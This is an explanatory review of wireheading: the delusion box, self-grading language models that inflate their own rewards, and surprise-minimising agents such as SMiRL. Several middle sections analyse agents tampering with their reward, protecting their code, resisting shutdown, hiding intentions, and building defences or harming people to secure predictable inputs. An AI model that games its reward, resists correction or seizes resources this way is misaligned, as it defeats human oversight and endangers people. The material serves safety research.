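Wireheading means gaining reward by acting on the reward signal itself instead of doing the task the signal was meant to measure. The name comes from experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats pressed a bar to send an electric current into the reward centre of their brains. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) argues that the delusion box exactly matches these experiments only for the reward-seeking agent. An agent without a reward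 signal can't wirehead in the original sense, although he considers the box a natural way to extend the idea to such agents.

The prediction-seeking agent is therefore a related case. It raises its score by changing the observations it has to predict, with no reward signal involved. Like the rats, it can alter the signal its score depends on.

Everitt and Hutter model wireheading with a function like Ring and Orseau's box, except that only the reward passes through it. They imagine a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A judge looks at the board and gives the correct reward, but the program receives it through a sensor. The function is the identity if the program leaves the sensor alone, but if the program makes the sensor always report 1, the function is constant and the program gets 1 whether or not it wins. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI,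 includes a similar shortcut in one of its grid worlds. An agent that reaches a certain tile can alter its sensors so that every later reward is about 10¹⁶, far more than it could get by following the rules.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) prove a result close to Statement 1. They assume that an agent can always manipulate its observed reward to reach the maximum of 1, and that the average reward from actions aimed at the task never exceeds some value below 1. The agent then does best by manipulating the reward at every step. A step spent on the task loses some reward on average, and the agent can't make up the loss later because manipulation already gives the maximum. The proof holds however little weight the agent gives to the future, even if only the next reward counts.

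The same reasoning applies to predictions. Suppose the agent knows that the box works, and that no other action gives it more than a 90% chance of a correct prediction. It then makes at least 0.1 fewer correct predictions on average for each step without the box, and it can't make up the difference later. If the agent has learned to predict the inner environment perfectly, it loses nothing by not using the box, so the reasoning no longer applies. This matches the indifference described above.

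Africa and Ting also trained two small language models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. In one condition, each model graded its own answers, and the grade was its reward. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised news articles in this condition, its average reward rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy was only about 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward came from an external measure. When it still graded itself but the grades didn't affect its reward, it overrated its summaries by less. Mistral-7B also inflated its grades for arithmetic but got about 75% of the answers right, so a system can manipulate its reward and still do the task.

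A trained system may also tamper with its reward when the best strategy would involve very little tampering. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents in a simple grid world three artificial needs that built up over time, and rewarded them for relieving these needs, up to a total of 0.75 per attempt. The agents also got a reward for fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs to zero. The best strategy that Metoyer found was to use this action once or twice and still reach the goal. But agents with the action learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. The agents with the action did not become skilled at tampering, and their choices remained close to random. When each use of the action reduced their reward by 0.1, they learned the task in every run.

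Metoyer's results suggest that an ideal agent's incentives are not enough to predict what a trained system will do. The delusion box also offers limited gain in a deterministic environment, but an agent that learns by trial and error might lose far more than an ideal agent.

### If the agent never finds the box

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident as it needs to be that a box exists. To get there, the agent has to try the right instruction and not just watch, because a world with a box produces the same observations as one without it while the box runs the identity program.

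An agent with a long horizon may have good reason to test for a box even if it considers one very unlikely. Suppose again that its best alternative is the coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The agent tries the constant program while still predicting heads. If there is no box and the instruction has no other effect, it loses nothing. If there is a box, it makes one error and then predicts the other m − 1 steps correctly, while the coin would give it 0.9m correct predictions on average. It therefore gains 0.1m − 1, which is positive for any horizon longer than ten steps, so over such a horizon the test is worth making however small the probability of a box.

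This depends on the agent believing that the trial is harmless. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) notes that AIXI may eventually decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that AIXI naturally stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. An agent that stops too soon has no way to correct the mistake. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but not generally those of actions it avoids.

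A prediction-seeking agent that has found a blank wall has no reason to look for a delusion box. It already expects to predict every observation correctly, and trying something new could only lower its score. An agent can therefore never find the box and still end up with observations that contain almost no information about the rest of the world.

### If the prior makes the box look dangerous

The prior can also prevent an agent from trying the box. Leike and Hutter show how to construct what they call a dogmatic prior for any routine that a computer could follow, such as one that never sends the box a new program. This prior puts most of its weight on a world that looks normal while the agent follows the routine but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The agent therefore sees no evidence against this world while it follows the routine.

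In one version, the agent gives this world a probability of about 91%. It then expects an average reward of at most about 0.09 from departing from the routine, so it will stick to the routine as long as it expects an average of more than 0.1 from doing so. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning (2016)* uses the same construction to conclude that AIXI's behaviour is optimal only relative to its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (2025)* points out that designers can reduce the problem by adding a separate mechanism for exploration.

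Leike and Hutter proved their result for agents that seek rewards. For a prediction-seeking agent, the threatened outcome would have to be a stream of noise. With thousands of possible observations, the agent would get almost every prediction wrong, which would be nearly as bad for it as no reward is for a reward-seeking agent. With only two, it would still be right about half the time, so the threat would be weaker.

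They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that counts only a fixed number of steps. Under this prior, the agent believes its actions have no effect on its observations during those steps. A prediction-seeking agent with this prior would have no reason to use the box or to avoid it.

These priors give every computable environment some probability, so they meet the formal definition of a universal prior. But Leike and Hutter built them to make an agent fail, and describe the indifference prior as unnatural. The constructions show that Statement 3 fails for some priors if we drop Ring and Orseau's assumption that the agent has already learned about the box.

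### If the horizon is short or the control is partial

A short horizon makes it harder for the agent to discover the box. If the agent counts only 30 future steps and might make up to 50 errors before it learns to rely on the constant program, the error bound doesn't guarantee that it will benefit from the box within those 30 steps. Leike and Hutter likewise point out that, for prediction in general, the bound guarantees nothing if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the number of steps that count.

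Once the agent is confident that the box works, a short horizon no longer keeps it from using the box. An agent that counts only the next observation, and assigns a probability of 0.99 to the box working, expects 0.99 correct predictions from the constant program and 0.9 from the biased coin, so it will choose the box.

The agent can also gain by controlling only part of what it observes. Suppose it has two cameras, each pointed at a fair coin, and has to predict both images. It will be right a quarter of the time, or half the time if it covers one camera. An unreliable box may be less attractive. If the box replaced the observation in only 80% of steps, and the agent predicted wrongly in the rest, the agent would do better to watch the biased coin.

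## What the agent does once its inputs are constant

With a reliable delusion box, the prediction-seeking agent gets every prediction right as long as it keeps sending the box the right program. In the first half of Ring and Orseau's paper, nothing can stop the agent from doing this, because its code lies outside the environment. They describe such agents as immortal, with nothing to lose by using the box. In the second half, they consider what happens if the environment can read and rewrite an agent's code.

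### Code that the environment can change

The agent's code is now stored in the inner environment, as a real program is stored in a computer's memory. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. Each action has three parts: a program for the box, an action for the inner environment, and the code the agent proposes to run next. The environment then returns an observation that includes the code that will actually run, which may differ from the agent's proposal. Ring and Orseau call an agent "mortal" if its code can change so that the agent no longer maximises its original utility.

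The agent takes this into account when it plans. In the earlier equations, the value of a history included the value of the best next action. It now includes the value of whatever action the new code would choose:

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))], where h′ = hao

Here c is the code in the observation o, and c(h′) is the action that this code outputs after the history h′. The utility function u is still the original one, so the agent judges what its successor would do by its own current aim.

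In a forum comment, *Is this a mathematical argument, or a verbal argument?*, a commenter asks why an agent willing to deceive itself would still care how long it lasts, when it could rewrite its reward logic so that everything counts as perfect. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that whether an agent would do this depends on how it evaluates the future. If it scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, it does best by switching to a function that always returns 1. If it uses its present utility function and foresees how new code would change its actions, it makes only harmless changes to itself. Ring and Orseau's equation describes an agent of the second kind, which answers the commenter's objection. But Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent will also resist designers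 who want to correct a badly chosen utility function.

### Why the agent acts as if it aims to survive

Ring and Orseau compare their agents with a "survival agent", which gets utility 1 at each step if its code is still the original code and 0 otherwise. This agent benefits from learning about dangers, but it may also stop exploring. In one of their examples, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the danger had passed.

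For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau analyse a special case with only two possible programs: the agent's own code and a "simpleton" that always makes the box pass on the raw observations. While its own code runs, the agent can use the box to get full utility at every step. If the simpleton replaced that code, the agent would face the raw observations of a complex world and make many prediction errors for a long time. They conclude that the informed agent, which knows the true environment, will behave much like the survival agent, protecting its code because no other program would keep the box running.

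They argue that the reward-seeking agent is exactly equivalent to the survival agent in a similar special case, but they claim only similar behaviour for the prediction-seeking agent. The loss from a replacement may be quite small. If a 1,000-bit deterministic program generates the observations, the earlier error bound limits the loss to about 1,000 errors, or 0.1% of the agent's possible score over a million steps.

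The result also depends on what the simpleton does with the box. In the reward-seeking case, Ring and Orseau use a different simpleton, which makes the box output 0 forever. If that program replaced the prediction-seeking agent, the observations would stay perfectly predictable, so the agent would lose nothing. It therefore has a reason to protect its code only if the replacement would make the observations harder to predict.

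### The choice between sight and accuracy

The informed agent knows all the dangers in advance, so it can avoid them with the box on. A learning agent has to discover the dangers, and it receives no information about them while the box is replacing its observations. Ring and Orseau call this the "cruel dilemma" of the prediction-seeking agent. The agent needs information to survive longer, but gathering it causes prediction errors and may itself be dangerous. The reward-seeking agent avoids the problem because it needs to alter only its reward. Ring and Orseau do not work out what the prediction-seeking agent would choose, and say only that it will probably find the box "quite appealing".

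In a simple model, the choice depends on the probability a that the agent predicts correctly at each step and the probability r that the environment alters the agent's code at each step. If the agent makes no correct predictions after an alteration, its code stays unaltered for 1/r steps on average, so its expected number of correct predictions over a very long horizon is about a/r.

| Choice | Accuracy | Risk per step | Expected correct predictions |
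|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the world | 0.7 | 0.001 | 700 |
| Go blind in a dangerous place | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Go blind in a safer place | 1 | 0.0012 | 833 |

The agent does better blind if the risk without sight is below 0.001/0.7, or about 0.0014. It will therefore accept a risk up to 43% higher in return for perfect accuracy. If it could already predict 99% of what it saw, it would accept an increase of only 1%. An agent has less reason to blind itself when its world is already predictable.

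An agent with a short horizon may blind itself with the box even in the dangerous place. Using the box for one step gains it an average of 0.3 correct predictions but raises the probability of losing all later ones by 0.009. Watching is better only if the agent expects more than 0.3/0.009, or about 33, correct predictions after this step. An agent that counts only 30 future steps can expect at most 30, so it uses the box.

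In the model, an alteration ends all correct predictions, which is a harsher assumption than in Ring and Orseau's special case. Their simpleton passes on the raw observations, and the agent's prediction rule would still get about 70% of them right. Watching then gives 0.7 correct predictions per step before and after a replacement, while going blind gives 1 per step before and 0.7 after. Going blind is therefore better at any level of risk, unless watching now would lengthen a later period with the box.

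The agent may also have an intermediate option, which Ring and Orseau do not discuss. The box can run any program, including one that outputs 1 as an alarm when the inner observation contains a sign of danger and 0 otherwise. The agent would predict 0 at every step and be wrong only when the alarm went off. If that happened in one step in a hundred, its accuracy would be 0.99. If the alarm also kept the risk at 0.001, the agent would expect about 990 correct predictions, leaving aside any errors it made while dealing with the danger. That is more than any of the three choices in the table. But the agent has to know what danger looks like before it can write the program, so the alarm would not warn it of new kinds of danger.

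### Whether the agent is dangerous

An agent with constant inputs may have withdrawn from the world and become harmless, or it may still be dangerous. *AGI and Wireheading*, an online forum thread about agents that seize control of their own reward, presents both views. If a flood of reward disrupted an agent's thinking, as a flood of dopamine might in a person, people could switch it off, but an agent whose thinking stayed intact might seize control of its off switch. The prediction-seeking agent fits neither case well, because the box leaves its reasoning intact but prevents it from seeing anyone coming to switch it off.

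Everitt and colleagues also describe both outcomes for agents that rewrite their own utility functions. In the worst case, the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards and may be hard to stop. In milder cases, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open exactly when each outcome would happen.

Whether a prediction-seeking agent resists shutdown depends largely on how its utility function treats shutdown. If the history continues with blank observations and the agent still counts them, shutdown gives it a perfect score and it has no reason to resist. If the history ends, the agent loses every correct prediction it could still have made. An agent that counts only the next observation has little reason to protect itself in either case.

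The more worrying possibility is that the agent makes its surroundings safe before it stops observing them. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with its environment. They don't say this of the prediction-seeking agent, but it is reasonable to infer it, since both agents have to give up information from the inner environment when they use the box.

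In the simple model, the agent could make more correct predictions by preparing before it goes blind. Suppose it can spend 1,000 steps watching the world and building defences, with an accuracy of 0.7 and a risk of 0.001 per step, and that the defences lower its risk while blind from 0.01 to 0.0001 per step. It has about a 37% chance of getting through the preparation unaltered, and expects about 440 correct predictions during it. If it gets through, it can expect another 10,000. The plan's expected total is therefore about 4,100 correct predictions, compared with 700 for always watching and 100 for going blind immediately.

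Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced reward-seeking agent may conclude that its goal is the reward signal itself, and then intervene to control it. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* presents the argument for general readers, using an agent whose reward is the number its camera records. The agent could always use more energy to reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person will damage the camera, so it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth to build a fortress around the camera. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that such an agent would have a reason to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take over.

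A prediction-seeking agent with a long horizon would have a similar incentive. Once the box makes its accuracy perfect, it can improve its score only by lasting longer. However, security lowers this agent's score more than it lowers a reward-seeking agent's, because it makes prediction errors whenever it looks at an unpredictable world. Suppose it counts 1,000 future steps and its risk of alteration is already one in a million per step. It then expects to lose only about half a correct prediction to alterations, so it would not accept even one extra error to remove the risk. The argument that more energy is always worth having applies to an agent that cares about its reward forever.

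These calculations also assume that the agent knows which events would alter its code. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) noted that researchers had mostly not studied agents that can change their own programs through actions whose effects the agents don't know at first. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, continuing to operate doesn't help with every aim, and a trained system may not act on the incentive an ideal agent would have.

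### If there is no delusion box

An agent without a box needs another way to control its inputs. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared agents with different rewards in simulated worlds. In one world, the agent could see only a small area around itself. One room was empty and the other contained moving particles, which the agent could stop permanently by tagging them. An agent rewarded for unsurprising observations often stayed in the empty room and left the particles moving. Another agent, rewarded for keeping its beliefs about the world stable, including beliefs about things out of view, found the particles and stopped them.

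Like the agent that hid, the prediction-seeking agent has a utility that depends only on what it observes. If it can go somewhere quiet, it has no reason to control what happens elsewhere unless that might disturb it.

The agent has more reason to interfere if it can't get away. Rhinehart and colleagues also used a shooting game in which the agent could turn and fire at approaching monsters but couldn't move from its spot. One agent, also rewarded for stable beliefs, tended to shoot the monsters it could see and then turn back and forth over the area it had just cleared. A prediction-seeking agent would have a similar reason to shoot there, since a cleared area is easier to predict than a moving monster.

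*Simplifying the environment* (2016) argues that almost any intelligent agent would find a simpler world useful, because planning in one takes less computation. *Survival Strategies* (2008) likewise advises that a system built to survive should control its environment to make it more predictable. Both kinds of agent would seek predictability as a means to some other end, whereas it is the prediction-seeking agent's whole aim.

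An agent can simplify the world without destroying things. *Simplifying the environment* points out that people make their surroundings more predictable by adding structure, such as buildings with a steady indoor climate. Destruction can also make the world harder to predict, because it replaces patterns that people have studied with unfamiliar conditions. A prediction-seeking agent that had learned a town's routines would make many new errors if it disrupted them, so it would disrupt them only if it expected a predictable period afterwards that was long enough to make up for those errors.

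The agent's utility function doesn't favour methods that spare people. Suppose it has a microphone that it can't cover, and people are talking nearby. It could move away, build a soundproof wall, pay the people to leave or kill them. If all four produced the same silence, the agent would choose among them only by the errors and risks each involved. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that their own agents might similarly trap or destroy living things unless cooperating with them was a better way to avoid future uncertainty.

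The agent also would not need people as a source of predictable observations. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes this point about an AI that seeks simple explanations for everything it observes, an aim the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for advanced AI. Schmidhuber expected such an AI to value people because they produce science and art. *Taking the AI's Perspective* argues that the AI could achieve its aim far better by building machines that generate complicated data from a simple starting number and then reveal the number. A prediction-seeking agent could use an even simpler machine, such as one that displays the same picture forever.

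## The dark room and agents that minimise surprise

A dark, silent room would suit a prediction-seeking agent almost as well as a delusion box, since it could predict nearly everything it observed there. Some neuroscientists hold that brains also work to minimise surprise. The dark-room problem is to explain why, if brains do this, people and other animals don't find a dark room and stay in it. Defenders of the theory have given several reasons why a creature that minimises surprise would leave the room, and the same reasons might lead Ring and Orseau's agent to keep watching the world.

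### The free-energy principle

The debate is mainly about the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. A living thing survives only while its body stays within a narrow range of conditions, so it has to avoid sensations that a healthy creature of its kind would be very unlikely to have, such as those of freezing or suffocating. Friston sums up the principle as "avoid surprises and you will last longer" in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012).

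Surprise here means surprisal, and not the feeling of being surprised. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, explains that a brain couldn't calculate the surprisal of a sensation exactly, because it would have to add up the contributions of every possible state of the world. It can work instead with a quantity called the free energy, F, which is never lower than the surprisal:

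F = −log₂ p(o) + D(Q‖p(x | o))

Here p(o) is the probability the brain's model assigns to the sensation o, and x is the hidden cause of that sensation. Q is what the brain believes about the cause, and p(x | o) is what it should believe according to the rules of probability.

Suppose someone hears a thump at night. Their model gives a 20% chance that the cat is out of its basket, in which case a thump has a probability of 0.9. Otherwise only the wind could cause one, with a probability of 0.1. The thump therefore has a probability of 0.26 and a surprisal of 1.94 bits. If the person still believes there is a 20% chance that the cat is out, their free energy is 2.69 bits. If they raise that to 69%, the correct figure after hearing the thump, it falls to 1.94 bits. No belief about the cause can lower it further, just as learning can't reduce an agent's average surprisal below the entropy of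 its source.

A creature can reduce its free energy by changing its beliefs or by acting to change its sensations. In Kenny's account, the brain predicts the bodily sensations of a movement, and reflexes then make the prediction come true.

Chris Thornton, an information theorist, explains the difficulty in the 2012 paper, which is written as a conversation among its three authors. If an agent's probabilities reflect only how often it has received each sensation, it does best by blocking its senses or moving to the least stimulating place it can find.

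### Creatures that expect food, light and movement

Friston replies that the problem rests on confusing two quantities. The entropy of sensations, H(s), is low in a dark room, but a creature minimises H(s | m), the average surprisal of its sensations under its own model m. This model includes the creature's body and instincts as well as what it has learned. Most animals have evolved to expect a varied world, so a dark room surprises them.

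Suppose a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 1/1000 at each moment and divides the rest equally among 16 street scenes. Its surprisal is about 10 bits in a dark room but only about 4 bits in the street, even though the street is much less regular. If the model never changes, the creature will leave the room to reduce its surprisal. Friston notes that some animals do have models suited to the dark, because they evolved to live in caves.

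Thornton objects that this makes the theory compatible with almost any behaviour. He imagines several camera robots at a football ground that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. One sees a pink blob and does nothing, because blobs are ordinary in its model. Another wanders around until it finds a tartan flag, the least surprising pattern in its model. A third recognises the blob as an elephant and flees. The principle of minimising surprise predicts none of these behaviours until someone specifies the model. The philosopher Andy Clark answers that natural selection would remove robots with unsuitable models, but he doubts that the principle alone can explain every important feature of the human mind.

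Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, revived the objection. They first reject the answer that hunger would drive a person out. Someone lying in a dark room can predict very well that they will get hungrier, so hunger causes little prediction error. They accept that a person who predicts "I don't linger in dark rooms" would have a reason to leave, but they think this kind of explanation explains too much. By the same reasoning, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that "reinforcing" explains nothing if it can account for any behaviour.

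They also ask why a thirsty person would drink. A person who predicts that they will drink can remove the prediction error by drinking or by predicting that they won't, and changing the prediction may be easier. If the prediction couldn't be revised, the person would have to drink, but people on hunger strike or a religious fast do seem to revise such predictions.

In their reply, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) argue that brains make "optimistic predictions". A starving animal's brain keeps predicting a healthy glucose level, and the animal looks for food to make the prediction true. Predictions resist evidence more strongly when they have higher precision, which is the confidence the brain gives them. Predictions about bodily needs have high precision from birth, and people acquire other confident predictions through habit or from those around them. In a hunger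 striker, a political commitment temporarily has higher precision than the prediction of being fed. Van de Cruys and colleagues say the theory is testable because, once we specify a creature's body, surroundings and initial expectations, everything it does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

Sun and Firestone's reply, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), describes a "Homeostatic Room" where a drip supplies nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature right. Every bodily expectation would come true there, yet most people would still want to leave. Defenders of the theory could add optimistic predictions, such as seeing friends and walking in the mountains. But a prediction is optimistic only if the person wants it to come true, so Sun and Firestone think this brings back the desires that the theory was meant to replace. They also note that people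 often try to prevent what they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask friends to stop them, but a brain that acts to fulfil its predictions should make them drink more.

Friston's reply shows that a creature can minimise surprise without seeking darkness. However, the explanation of where the creature goes depends mostly on its expectations, which must come from something other than the aim of predicting well.

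### Why the prediction-seeking agent would stay

Ring and Orseau's agent has no fixed expectations. Its prior ρ contains only beliefs, and it revises all of them as observations arrive. Suppose it starts with the same model of the street and the dark as the creature above, but also gives a probability of 1/1000 to the hypothesis that the room it has just entered is always dark. Its surprisal then falls quickly:

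| Moment in the dark room | 1 | 2 | 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creature with a fixed model | 10.0 bits | 10.0 bits | 10.0 bits | 29.9 bits |
| Agent that learns | 9.0 bits | 1.0 bit | 0.0 bits | 10.0 bits |

The agent's total surprisal in the dark room can't exceed about 10 bits, however long it stays, because it gave the correct hypothesis a probability of 1/1000. On the street, its surprisal would be about 4 bits at every moment, so the total would exceed 10 bits within three moments. With the right-or-wrong utility, the agent makes a single error in the room and then predicts darkness correctly every time.

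Solomonoff's prior, which favours short programs, makes staying in the dark room even more attractive. A program that outputs the same thing forever is very short, so a constant stream is among the least surprising things the agent could observe.

A designer could give the agent fixed expectations by scoring each observation o with log₂ p̃(o), where the probabilities p̃ never change. The agent's utility would then depend on which observation it receives, not on whether it predicted that observation, so it would behave like a reward-seeking agent whose reward is log₂ p̃(o).

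Such an agent would leave a dark room, but it would still have a reason to use a delusion box, which could show it food and light whether or not there were any. What the box showed might not resemble normal life. If p̃ gives light a probability of 0.7 and darkness 0.3, constant light has an average surprisal of 0.51 bits, while a stream with the expected mixture has 0.88 bits, so the agent would choose constant light. In Kenny's account, future sensations have to follow the whole range typical of the organism. An agent with that aim could use the box to play itself a recording of an ordinary day.

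Recent work in this tradition also specifies preferences separately from beliefs. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), which models how people read visual displays, gives the simulated viewer a "prior preference distribution" over future outcomes. *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026) has an agent plan actions that return it to preferred states. These agents minimise surprise relative to a goal their designers chose, so they are not pure prediction-seekers.

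### Whether planning ahead makes an agent curious

A creature might also leave the dark room because exploring now will help it predict better later. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, make this argument in another reply to Sun and Firestone. They say that an agent has to reduce its uncertainty about the world if it is to minimise prediction error over a long period, so it will accept some extra error in the short term. In their mathematical version, the agent chooses actions with a low expected free energy, G:

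G = −(expected value of log₂ p̃(o)) − (expected information gain)

The first part is the expected surprisal of the observation under the agent's preferences p̃. The second part subtracts how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world.

In the earlier example, the agent chooses between looking at a blank wall and looking at a lamp that is equally likely to be always on or always off. Suppose it has no preference among seeing the wall, the lamp on and the lamp off, so p̃ gives each a probability of 1/3. The first part of G is then 1.58 bits for both actions and gives the agent no reason to prefer the lamp. The second part subtracts the information the agent expects to gain, which is 0 bits for the wall and 1 bit for the lamp. G is therefore 1.58 bits for the wall and 0.58 bits for the lamp, so the agent looks at the lamp.

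Seth and colleagues say that the second part follows naturally from the mathematics of minimising surprise. But three of the four had earlier concluded, in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020), that exploration doesn't follow directly from minimising free energy into the future. Ordinary free energy includes a penalty for changing beliefs, which keeps the brain from reading too much into a single sensation. When Millidge and colleagues extended free energy to future observations in what they consider the most natural way, the penalty remained, and the resulting objective discouraged exploration. Subtracting the expected information gain from this objective gives G.

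They then proposed a different objective, which measures the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires. This objective also rewards gathering information, so a designer can have a principled reason for building a curious agent. But that reason depends on how the designer defines the agent's aim, and it doesn't apply to an agent that only minimises its future errors.

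The prediction-seeking agent is an example of this. If it can watch a blank wall, it has no reason to find out whether the lamp is on, however far ahead it plans. Planning ahead makes it explore only when its best available option still involves prediction errors, or when something might disturb the room. Sun and Firestone complain that Seth and colleagues never say how far ahead a brain looks, but the distance makes no difference for an agent that has found a perfectly predictable room.

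Sun and Firestone also doubt that long-run accuracy explains enough human behaviour. They cite a terminally ill person who finally takes an exciting trip, with little time left to benefit from better predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework for producing testable models rather than something to test directly.

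Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, worked out what happens when an agent's preferences match its predictions. Their agents learn a model of a small simulated world by strengthening the parts that led to correct predictions, and use expected free energy to choose actions. To make the agents favour predictable outcomes while they were still learning, Pazem and colleagues set the preferences equal to the model's forecast of what would happen next, averaged over all the actions the agent might take.

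With these preferences, the expected free energy of an action becomes the divergence between what would follow that action and what would follow an average action. An agent that minimises it chooses the action that makes the least difference. Suppose an agent in the corner of a grid chooses among four directions with equal probability. Two run into walls and leave it where it is, and the other two each lead to a new square. The divergence is 1 bit for staying put and 2 bits for each move, so the agent stays. Pazem and colleagues recognised this as the dark-room problem and avoided it by reversing the sign, so that the agents sought actions with the largest divergence.

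Pazem and colleagues tested this in a grid of nine squares where several squares had the same smell, so an agent had to remember its path to know where it was. By the end of training, agents that acted at random predicted about 60 steps in a row correctly, while agents with the reversed sign predicted up to 69. The experiment shows that the reversal can work, but they didn't run the version that, according to their mathematics, would stay still.

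Pazem and colleagues may have seen something similar in agents trained to reach food. When a strongly reversed sign made these agents avoid both exploration and their goal, they predicted only about 28 steps in a row. The researchers suggest that the agents had no incentive to leave the area they could already predict, and so never learned the rest of the grid.

### SMiRL: surprise as a training signal

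Other researchers have trained agents to minimise surprise and watched what they did. Berseth, Geng and colleagues, in *SMiRL* (2019, revised 2021), introduced "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". The agent's reward at each step is

r = log p(s)

Here s is the new state of the game, and p is a simple statistical model that the agent fits to the states it has already visited in the same episode. The more familiar a state is, the higher the reward. The agent also receives the model's current settings as an input, so it can plan for how the states it visits now will affect which states are familiar later.

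In this version of Tetris, the board has 40 squares and the model records how often a block has filled each one. If a square has been empty 90% of the time, the surprise is 0.15 bits when it is empty and 3.32 bits when it is filled. The agent therefore does best if the board always looks much the same. New pieces keep falling, so it can keep the board that way only by clearing rows.

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with two methods that reward novelty, ICM and RND, and with an "oracle" trained on the real aim of each game. After 3,000 rounds of training, SMiRL played Tetris almost perfectly. It matched the oracle and had no deaths, although it received no reward for surviving or clearing rows. The novelty-seeking agents made increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse over time.

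The results were similar in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, where enemies throw fireballs. SMiRL learned to dodge them, while the novelty-seeking agents did worse as training went on. SMiRL also controlled a simulated humanoid robot in three tasks. The robot braced itself at the edge of a cliff, jumped forward to stay on a treadmill moving at 1 metre per second, and kept its balance on a pedestal while objects flew at it. It fell less often in all three tasks as SMiRL learned. The novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal. SMiRL alone didn't learn to walk well on the treadmill, but it did better when Berseth and colleagues added a reward for novelty.

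The haunted house tested planning. Enemies chase the agent through a building with a safe room at the far end, and the doors to that room change position in every episode. Looking for the doors exposes the agent to unfamiliar sights, but the safe room is much more predictable than the rest of the house. SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find it. With a bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors and accept more surprise early on so that it would have much less later. This supports part of Seth and colleagues' argument, because minimising long-run surprise gave the agent a reason to search. But the agent needed a separate bonus to learn that searching was worthwhile, and once it reached the safe room it had no further reason to explore.

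Unlike the prediction-seeking agent, SMiRL uses a model that records how often each state occurs but ignores the order. If a light switches on and off at every step, the prediction-seeking agent can learn the pattern and then predict it without error. SMiRL's model would give each state a probability of about one half, or 1 bit of surprise per step, so SMiRL would prefer a light that never changed. It therefore has a stronger incentive to keep its surroundings still than an agent that accepts any regular pattern.

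### Worlds where order takes skill

SMiRL learned useful skills because it was in environments that became disordered if it did nothing, which Berseth and colleagues call "unstable". In a static environment, such as a dark room, nothing unexpected happens unless the agent causes it. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that SMiRL "may trivially find low entropy policies" in static environments.

To measure the difference, they compared SMiRL and the novelty-seeking method RND with an agent that acts at random. In an unstable world, random behaviour produces about as much disorder as RND, and SMiRL can greatly reduce it. In a stable world, random behaviour produces little disorder, so only RND changes it much. Adding the two methods' changes in entropy relative to the random agent gives a score that is negative for unstable worlds and positive for stable ones.

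| Game | Change with RND | Change with SMiRL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom: Defend the Line | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom: Take Cover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault | +11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | +5.8 | +0.3 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

The last four are Atari games. Berseth and colleagues found that most Atari games lacked the clear negative score that their own tasks had, and expected SMiRL to do poorly on them. Assault was an exception, in which SMiRL hid on the left of the screen but shot ships well.

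The score doesn't measure whether reducing disorder takes skill. In Gravitar, SMiRL reduced entropy by more than twice as much as in Tetris, yet the game counts as stable because the novelty-seeker increased entropy by even more. An agent in an unstable world can also have an easy way to make its observations predictable. For example, the robot at the cliff would no longer need to balance if it could switch off its sensors.

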